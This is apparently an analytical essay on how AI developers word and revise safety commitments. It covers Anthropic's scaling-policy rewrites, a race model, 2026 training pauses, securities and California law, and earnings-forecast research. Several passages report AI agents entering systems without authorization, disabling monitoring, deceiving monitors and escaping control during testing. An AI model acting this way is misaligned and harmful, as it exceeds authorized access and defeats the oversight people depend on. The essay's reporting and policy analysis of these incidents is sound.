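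Anthropic kept the commitment in version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, but broadened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then make the case to the US government for regulation. Because an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception, all of Anthropic's safeguards had become conditional in principle. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and the first page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

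Anthropic also removed some of the detail from its safety policy. Its changelog records that version 2.0 replaced a fixed safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the danger threshold with informal estimates. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed them. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it decided that they didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that people were more likely to misuse a model by tricking the public version. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the promise just before it would have become expensive to keep.

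Something similar happened in February 2026. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it would publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold, keeping only a higher one. It didn't avoid the subject, though, since it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

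Anthropic made this change on 24 February in version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. It removed its general commitment to pause and divided its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. These include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which the old policy had presented as Anthropic's own obligation.

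Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations. One is when it clearly leads with a highly capable model, as described earlier. The other is when every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. If only one competitor develops a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

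Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the pause commitment. In April, it added that it remained free to pause in other cases. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.4, from 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

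The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls public but non-binding. Some of these are easier to check than the old promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal, set in February, to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it met the goal in October. Anthropic judged its own success, though it said in advance how it would make the comparison.

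### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which each company would do better if all were careful but loses by being careful alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

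The race model only partly supports this argument. In the earlier example, Larkfield leads by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If Larkfield binds itself to a care level of 0.9, the rival can win with a care level of just under 0.7. The rival then has less reason to cut corners, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. But Larkfield loses the race and its payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.35, so it would rather not make the promise.

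Now suppose the rival doesn't believe in the danger and chooses a care level of 0.3 whatever anyone else does. Larkfield could beat this rival with a care level of just under 0.5. If it binds itself to 0.9 instead, the rival wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%. So Anthropic's argument is much stronger if its rivals are careless because they don't believe in the danger than if they are careless because they are in a hurry. Anthropic doesn't say which of its rivals fall into each group.

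The company gives other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some biological studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. It found little interest in regulation in Washington. No single company could have put in place some of the safeguards it might have needed later. RAND, a research organisation, has said that one level of security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for openly withdrawing a promise instead of weakening it with vague wording.

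GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real, and prefers an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. But it argues that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have spurred governments to act. A report that admits a risk is too high but explains why the company is going ahead anyway won't have the same effect. GovAI also thinks Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem. The company could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of the most capable models.

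GovAI also notes that Anthropic has reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place instead of the stronger ones.

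The new list of unconditional safeguards resembles Amador and colleagues' solution, which sets a minimum and allows discretion above it. But the ASL-3 protections were already in place, so this minimum stops Anthropic from weakening its safeguards without requiring it to do more as its models become more dangerous. GovAI's proposals would raise the minimum without committing Anthropic to an open-ended pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that rigid promises can distort safety work.

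### What other developers did with their promises

GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

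Several reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. The grades also rest largely on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot. Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the index penalizes developers who let customers modify their models. But it is easier to establish whether a company has weakened a written pledge than what grade it deserves.

The finding shows that four leading developers moved in the same direction, but not that the others copied Anthropic. Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Its conditions included announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival. The companies may all have faced the same pressure. If so, p in Larkfield's calculation is probably low for promises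 to pause, even if it is high for publishing a framework.

### The stops of 2026

Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the company's first pause: the Hugging Face attack and "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to count as Critical under its Preparedness Framework. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release.

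OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this, because the company had not yet classed Astra as Critical. The framework probably still influenced the decision, since OpenAI cited the threshold as a reason. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, but the duty to halt then applied only until the company met its own standard for safeguards. By 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

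OpenAI stopped twice more that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The company described a balance between the model's persistence and its unauthorized behaviour but did not cite a threshold in its framework, so it is hard to say that a written promise compelled either decision. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the delay but argued that such choices should not depend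 solely on a company's voluntary process.

The pauses probably hurt OpenAI to some extent. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But Sam Altman said that the August pause would affect more distant releases and that new models were still coming soon. Some readers suspected that "safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the real reason for a pause. A company that is short of computers for paying customers may also lose less than usual by stopping training.

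On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors didn't panic, although one morning's trading proves little.

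Amodei presented the six-week delay as voluntary. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible, because a six-week delay is easier for a company to bear than a pause with no end date, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". These companies have chosen to stop for weeks at a time, so the claim that no company will slow down unless its rivals do is too strong. But there is no known case of a company continuing a pause while a rival took a clear lead.

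None of these decisions would have been easy to predict from the companies' written policies, since OpenAI stopped before its promise applied and Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise when it stopped. Leaving so much to a company's discretion makes it harder for outsiders to plan, even when the company uses that discretion cautiously.

Amodei's essay also contains a more exact promise. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether it waited 14 days, but Anthropic will decide which models advance the frontier.

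## How legal exposure shapes the wording

Amodei made his 14-day promise on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). Anthropic now has to consider lawsuits, often class actions, from shareholders who lost money after buying at a price inflated by a misleading statement. Judges dismiss many of these suits early and companies usually settle the rest, so a company's lawyers prefer wording that will get a suit dismissed.

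Suppose Larkfield is also a public company. It could publish a precise sentence:

> We will not release a model until tests show that it raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points or less.

Or it could publish a vague one:

> We are committed to releasing our models responsibly.

Larkfield then releases the model that scored 14 points. A newspaper finds out, the shares fall, and shareholders claim that the sentence misled them.

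### How Larkfield could defend each sentence

A company sued by investors over a vague safety commitment probably needs only one defence, that the statement was immaterial. Investors can sue only over material statements, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Judges treat general self-praise as immaterial "puffery" because it is too vague for anyone to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned over violations of the ethics code he had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the company, holding that such a code states aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. A judge could easily reach the same conclusion about an aspirational safety policy.

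Courts don't always excuse safety claims as puffery, particularly when a company talks a lot about safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a judge let shareholders sue over the company's safety claims, which it had repeated often and supported with a published accident rate.

Larkfield can't easily call its precise sentence puffery, since an investor could reasonably rely on a limit of 10 points. But it may have another defence. In 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, partly because companies complained that the fear of lawsuits kept them from publishing forecasts. The act created a safe harbour, which shields forward-looking statements from liability if they meet stated conditions. These statements include revenue forecasts and managers' plans for their products.

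A company can protect itself from shareholder suits over a forward-looking statement by identifying it as one and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the outcome. Even without good warnings, shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. So Larkfield could publish its exact limit and warn investors that it might exceed it if a rival had already released a similar model. This makes the number legally safe to publish, but people who read the promise without the warning will think it is firmer than it is.

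The safe harbour does not cover private companies, lawsuits by the government, or initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Investors in an IPO can also sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration statement, the document it files with the regulator, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

In an IPO, Larkfield would have to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast isn't misleading if specific warnings around it make the risk clear. In 1993, a federal appeals court used it to reject a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus, which described the bonds to buyers, had stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but had also explained in detail why it might not. The court added that a general warning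 about risk would ordinarily not have been enough.

| Defence | Precise sentence | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Puffery | Unlikely to work | Probably enough to get the suit dismissed |
| Safe harbour, for a company that is already public | Works if Larkfield gave specific warnings, or if nobody can prove it knew the sentence was false | Uncertain, since "are committed" may describe the present, but rarely needed |
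| Bespeaks caution, including in an IPO | Works only with specific warnings | Rarely needed |

US securities law therefore doesn't force companies to be vague. But the vague sentence saves Larkfield the work of writing warnings to go with it and keeping them up to date.

Neither kind of warning protects a false statement about the present. If Larkfield writes that an outside laboratory tests every model, and no laboratory does, warning that tests might not happen is no defense. This gives its lawyers a reason to replace descriptions of what the company does with descriptions of what it intends or believes. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is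 therefore easier to defend than "Our safeguards are adequate".

### Are the warnings informative?

Companies that want the safe harbour's protection are supposed to give investors useful warnings. *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), by Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, examines whether they do by comparing US companies' disclosures in two periods. After the 1995 act, companies could choose to list their risks in annual reports to help them qualify for the protection. From late 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required most companies to list their risks.

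While the lists were voluntary, companies with a higher risk of being sued disclosed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. Their warnings were also significantly more informative about how risky the company was. After the SEC's rule took effect, companies with a lower risk of being sued improved their warnings, and the differences shrank.

This is evidence against the idea that fear of lawsuits simply makes companies say less. But companies that are likely to be sued may also have more to warn about. The study also looked at warnings rather than promises, and a company can describe what might go wrong in more detail without being more specific about what it will do.

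Investors seem to prefer specific warnings. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' warnings mentioned details such as particular people, places and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific warnings, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. But courts and regulators may encourage the opposite. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that judges and regulators were less likely to object to longer warnings with more standard language. If companies' lawyers have noticed this too, they have a reason to write long, standard warnings that cover every risk.

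### What Anthropic told investors

The safe harbour didn't apply to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, because it contains the prospectus for the company's IPO. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

Some of the warnings are quite specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to get administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

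Anthropic could have made itself look better by writing only that people may circumvent the safeguards. That would be true, but an investor might infer that nobody had done it yet. Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, already had, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the warning. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a good reason to include the words "have been", even if Anthropic would have been just as candid without their advice.

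Anthropic was less direct about whether AI could kill everyone. It wrote in the filing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is hard to dispute because it establishes only that people have raised concerns, not whether the company shares them. Amodei has been much less guarded, putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and accuses Anthropic of downplaying both the danger and its willingness to sacrifice anything for safety.

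Anthropic faced legal risk whether its filing stressed the danger or played it down. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out that if a company described the danger as bluntly as its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could quote the filing as a signed admission. But if it played the danger down, Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk would contradict the filing. By attributing the concerns partly to people "within our organization", Anthropic could acknowledge Hubinger's view without adopting it.

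The safety promises in Anthropic's filing can be much looser than its warnings. On the cover, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility". It would be hard to prove that a company had broken that commitment. Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It probably believes this, but the warning would also help it in court if its safeguards fell behind.

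Frank warnings don't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share offering much. It raised $81.3 billion, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. Investors had heard most of the warnings before, so the offering doesn't show what would happen if a company disclosed a serious danger for the first time.

### When a company has to follow its own framework

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, penalizes broken safety promises more directly. Since January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework. The same maximum applies if a developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

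If Larkfield puts its precise sentence in the framework, releasing the 14-point model is a clear violation. If it uses the vague one, the attorney general first has to convince a judge that a responsible company would have waited. Two developers could release equally dangerous models after the same test, and only the one that made the clearer promise would be easy to fine. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises.

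A dispute over OpenAI's safety framework shows how ambiguity can help a developer accused of breaking its commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The drafters may have meant this, but clearer wording would have either required OpenAI to add the safeguards or left the accusation without a basis.

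The fine is tiny for the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In the earlier breach condition, g > qL, such a fine adds almost nothing to L. Developers probably have more to fear from an official finding that they broke a safety promise, which could alarm customers and help other people sue. A precise promise also makes that finding easier to reach.

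SB 53 also limits how vague a developer can be by requiring its framework to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, how it protects its models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. According to Anthropic's post endorsing the bill, developers also have to summarize their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, explain what they did to fulfil their frameworks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer such as Larkfield could still loosen an inconvenient promise, but if it materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

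These rules require developers to address each subject but don't settle how much detail they must give. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims about those practices. Loosely worded frameworks undermine that verification, because officials can't verify a claim if they don't know what would make it false. By asking for more detail, California would reduce the advantage that vague developers have over precise ones.

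### Anthropic's two documents

Companies can also respond to SB 53 by putting their legal obligations and their other promises in separate documents. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The framework also explains how the company tests its models in tiers, protects them from theft and responds to incidents.

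If the compliance framework is the only one that counts for SB 53, Anthropic can be fined for violating that framework but not for violating its voluntary policy. Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, including when it would delay development, are in the voluntary policy. These are among the most expensive promises it could have to keep. Anthropic would still risk a fine for lying in the voluntary policy about how it manages catastrophic risks, but a company can sincerely announce a plan and abandon it later.

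A company may also have a more innocent reason for keeping two documents. A compliance framework has to follow the headings in a statute, and the company may want a separate place to try out ideas that go beyond the law. Anthropic has rewritten its voluntary policy several times in 2026, and it might have attempted less if every sentence could have led to a fine. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework could have a similar purpose.

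A company would write two documents under either explanation, so the fact that it has both doesn't show its motive. If it removed a demanding promise from the enforceable document but kept advertising it in the voluntary one, that would be better evidence. Readers may not notice which document a promise is in. Anthropic presents both documents under a single heading on a web page about how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, although the law requires one of them.

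### The suits against OpenAI

Careful wording protects a company less against claims about what it did than against claims about what it said. In September 2026, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It argued that the company broke California law by failing to control hundreds of AI agents it knew were misbehaving, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Promising less about safety would have done little to weaken that argument.

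California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of both endangering and misleading the public. The accusation of endangerment supports a public nuisance claim and depends mainly on OpenAI's conduct, while the accusation of misleading the public depends partly on what the company said. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive because the company was developing models that ignored instructions, deceived monitors and attacked other organisations.

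Bonta is using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, and ChatGPT has so many users that the total could exceed that fine. Bonta also doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a particular promise. OpenAI could still argue that its general assurances were puffery, but a company that worries about this law has a reason to avoid even vague claims that make it sound safer than it is.

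The suit may also affect how much developers admit. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But OpenAI cites its detailed reports as evidence that it takes the problem seriously, and says Bonta has singled it out for a challenge that every major AI company faces.

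Publishing less would also be risky. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The state can use the 27 disclosed incidents as evidence of danger, and the gap as evidence that OpenAI misled people.

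## What earnings forecasts show about avoiding checkable targets

Like AI developers, executives who forecast their company's profits decide how far to commit themselves in public. They make this decision much more often than developers rewrite safety frameworks. The forecasts are voluntary, and the company's accounts soon show how accurate they were. Researchers can also tell whether a forecast was good or bad news by comparing it with those published by stock analysts.

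Suppose Larkfield earned $0.80 a share last year and privately expects to earn $1.00 this year. It can put its forecast in four forms.

| Form | What Larkfield could publish | If it then earns $0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Point | "We expect to earn $1.00 a share." | It missed by 15 cents |
| Range | "We expect to earn between $0.90 and $1.10 a share." | It missed by 5 cents |
| One-sided bound | "We expect to earn at least $0.80 a share." | It was right |
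| Words alone | "We expect a solid year." | People can argue about it |

Some forecasts made in words can be checked. *The Roles that Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play* (Choi, Myers and colleagues, 2010) gives the example "earnings will be better next year", which anyone can check against the accounts. In Lipman's terms, this forecast is coarse rather than vague. Studies of forecasts therefore mostly show when managers prefer coarse targets to exact ones, which is only part of the choice between Larkfield's two safety promises.

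Choi and colleagues collected 16,872 forecasts that 2,735 US companies made between 1995 and 2004. The share of point forecasts fell from 49% to 12% over those years, while the share of ranges rose from 42% to 82%. Of the companies that forecast twice, 46% used a different form the second time, so managers weren't just following a fixed company habit.

### Good news in numbers, bad news in words

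Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, studied a random sample of 93 NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. Managers tended to forecast the whole year's earnings as a single figure or a range when the news was good, but to describe the current quarter in words when it was bad.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain this very well, because managers usually know more about a quarter that is partly over than about a whole year. But a company that has just lost a big customer may know that the quarter will be bad before it knows how bad. It may also want to warn investors quickly, since Skinner argues that companies disclose bad news early partly to avoid lawsuits.

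Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Among numerical forecasts, 29% of those that matched or beat analysts' expectations gave a single figure, compared with 19% of those that fell short. When they instead classified forecasts as good or bad news by how the share price reacted, the gap narrowed to 23% against 21%. Forecasts were also less precise the further they were from market expectations, especially when the news was bad.

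Choi and colleagues measured managers' uncertainty by the gap between each forecast and the profit the company later reported. In some tests, larger gaps went with less exact forecasts. In others, this was true only when profits fell short of the forecast. But surprising forecasts also tended to be inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two measures, so it is hard to tell whether managers gave vague forecasts because they were unsure or because they wanted to soften bad news. Choi and colleagues also cite more direct evidence of motive, a survey in which some finance chiefs admitted that they didn't mind "fuzziness" in bad news.

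This greater precision about good news is the opposite of the pattern in the cheap-talk game, where Larkfield reported bad news in narrow ranges and good news in one wide range, probably because nobody in that game could check the message later. A manager who announces an exact, flattering figure will soon look foolish if it is false, so investors have some reason to believe it. Yuanyuan Ma (2019) gets the same result in a model where shareholders can sue if they bought at an inflated price. Managers in the model still reveal only a range, but they are more precise about good news.

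### When the manager is about to trade

Investors react more strongly to precise forecasts than to vague ones. A manager about to sell shares therefore has an incentive to be precise about good news and vague about bad news, while a manager about to buy has the opposite incentive. Cheng, Luo and Yue (2013), in *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision*, tested whether managers act on these incentives, using 10,799 forecasts from 1999 to 2006. They measured precision by the width of the forecast range, counting a single-number forecast as zero width, and compared forecasts made before insiders' sales or purchases with other forecasts.

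Managers varied the precision of their forecasts in ways that fit their trading interests. Before insiders sold shares, forecasts of good news were more precise than usual and forecasts of bad news were less precise, and before they bought, the pattern was reversed. This is the best evidence in these studies that self-interest affects precision, because neither uncertainty nor a general fear of lawsuits would easily explain the reversal. Managers choose when to trade, so this isn't a true experiment, but Cheng and colleagues also tested whether precision was influencing the trades and concluded that this did not drive their results.

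The effect was weaker in companies with more institutional investors, who tend to watch managers closely, and stronger where investors had trouble judging how much managers knew. Managers were also more willing to depart from their usual precision by being vaguer than by being more exact, presumably because an exact forecast is easier to prove wrong.

### Lawsuits can work in both directions

Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002), in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure*, compared US companies with companies in Canada, where shareholders sued far less. Their data covered 115,751 company-years from 1993 to 1996, mostly before the US safe harbour existed. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, made them more precise and looked further ahead. They also forecast more when profits were rising, whereas US managers were relatively more likely to forecast in the middle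 of a year when profits were falling.

These differences remained after Baginski and colleagues allowed for company size, growth, how much profits varied and several other factors. Fear of lawsuits would explain them, but so might another difference between the two countries, such as what investors expect to hear.

Two US court rulings changed the legal risk for some companies and not others, which allows a closer comparison. A 1999 appeals court decision made shareholder suits harder to bring in California and other western states, and a 2007 Supreme Court ruling largely removed the difference. The American Accounting Association describes research which found that companies in those states became more likely to issue forecasts after the 2007 ruling, even though they had become easier to sue. The researchers concluded that companies often use disclosure to deter lawsuits.

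That seems to contradict the Canadian evidence about how often companies forecast, but not the evidence about precision, which the court study didn't measure. A company afraid of being sued could easily forecast more often but less exactly. In Ma's model, the effect on precision also depends on how severe the liability already is, and beyond a certain level, heavier liability makes managers less precise.

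### Exact because overconfident

Some managers give exact forecasts because they don't realise how little they know. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* reports on a study in which finance chiefs gave ranges meant to contain the stock market's return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time.

Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, looked for the same fault in company forecasts. They classified chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held stock options they could have exercised at a large profit, because doing so kept a lot of their own money at risk in the company. In a sample of 2,179 US companies from 2001 to 2010, these executives forecast narrower ranges and were more likely to miss their own forecasts. Companies at high risk of litigation gave wider ranges, and the difference in width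 was about two and a half times the difference associated with overconfidence.

Executives who kept their stock options made more biased forecasts than others did. If they had kept them because of good private information, one would expect their forecasts to be better. Hribar and Yang got similar results at 607 large companies by counting how often the press described the chief executive as confident or cautious. The two measures of overconfidence are barely correlated (0.04), which is a little worrying. The results also came mainly from companies that forecast sporadically.

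Hribar and Yang left out forecasts that contained no numbers because they had no objective way to decide whether a company had missed one. Investors have the same problem, which is one reason a nervous manager might prefer to give such forecasts.

An exact promise therefore does not always mean that a firm knows what it is doing. If Larkfield's founder is certain that the company can protect its models from any thief within a year, Larkfield may sincerely publish that deadline and then miss it. A more realistic founder might have made a vaguer promise.

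### Do managers mind being checked?

*Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* (Bozanic, Roulstone and Van Buskirk, 2015) qualifies the impression so far that managers dislike checkable targets when the news is bad or the future is unclear. The study used software to sort the sentences in 67,276 quarterly announcements from 2004 to 2014. On average, an announcement contained 11.6 sentences about the future, only 0.6 of which gave a figure for earnings. Most studies miss the rest because they rely on databases of formal forecasts. Chuk, Matsumoto and Miller (2012) had already found that one widely used database differs systematically from what companies put in their press releases.

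When uncertainty was high, companies published fewer earnings figures but more statements of other kinds. Bozanic and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that managers were afraid of being checked, which would lead them to describe earnings in words instead of figures. The other was that they were afraid of promising something they couldn't control, which would lead them to avoid the subject of earnings but still give figures for things they could control, such as how many stores they would open.

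The evidence fit the second explanation much better. Words about earnings also became rarer, and on three of the five measures of uncertainty, their drop wasn't clearly smaller than the drop in earnings figures. Figures on other subjects generally became more common. The uncertainty measures mostly capture investors' uncertainty rather than managers', and sorting sentences by keywords is crude. Even so, managers seem quite willing to publish a checkable target if they expect to meet it.

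### What carries over to AI safety

Frontier developers' documents show a similar pattern. Anthropic is exact about its risk reports and its 14-day wait, both of which it controls. It is much less exact about whether its future safeguards will be good enough, which depends partly on discoveries nobody has made yet.

But a developer also controls whether it pauses, so this can't fully explain why promises to pause are so loose. It doesn't control the test result that would trigger the pause, or how much business its rivals would take in the meantime. Unlike a retailer that promises to open 50 stores and knows roughly what they will cost, a developer that promises to pause until its model is safe doesn't know whether the pause will last two weeks or two years.

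The comparison with earnings is weakest for claims about catastrophic risk, which has no agreed unit of measurement and no annual results to check forecasts against. Suppose a finance chief claims that her forecast ranges contain the actual result 80% of the time, but only four of her next ten do. If the forecasts are independent, that record is about 44 times as likely with a true success rate of 36% as with one of 80%. Investors could detect her overconfidence after two and a half years of quarterly forecasts.

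Suppose Larkfield claims that its models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the real figure is 3%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% at the claimed rate and 74% at the real one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether Larkfield was right, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

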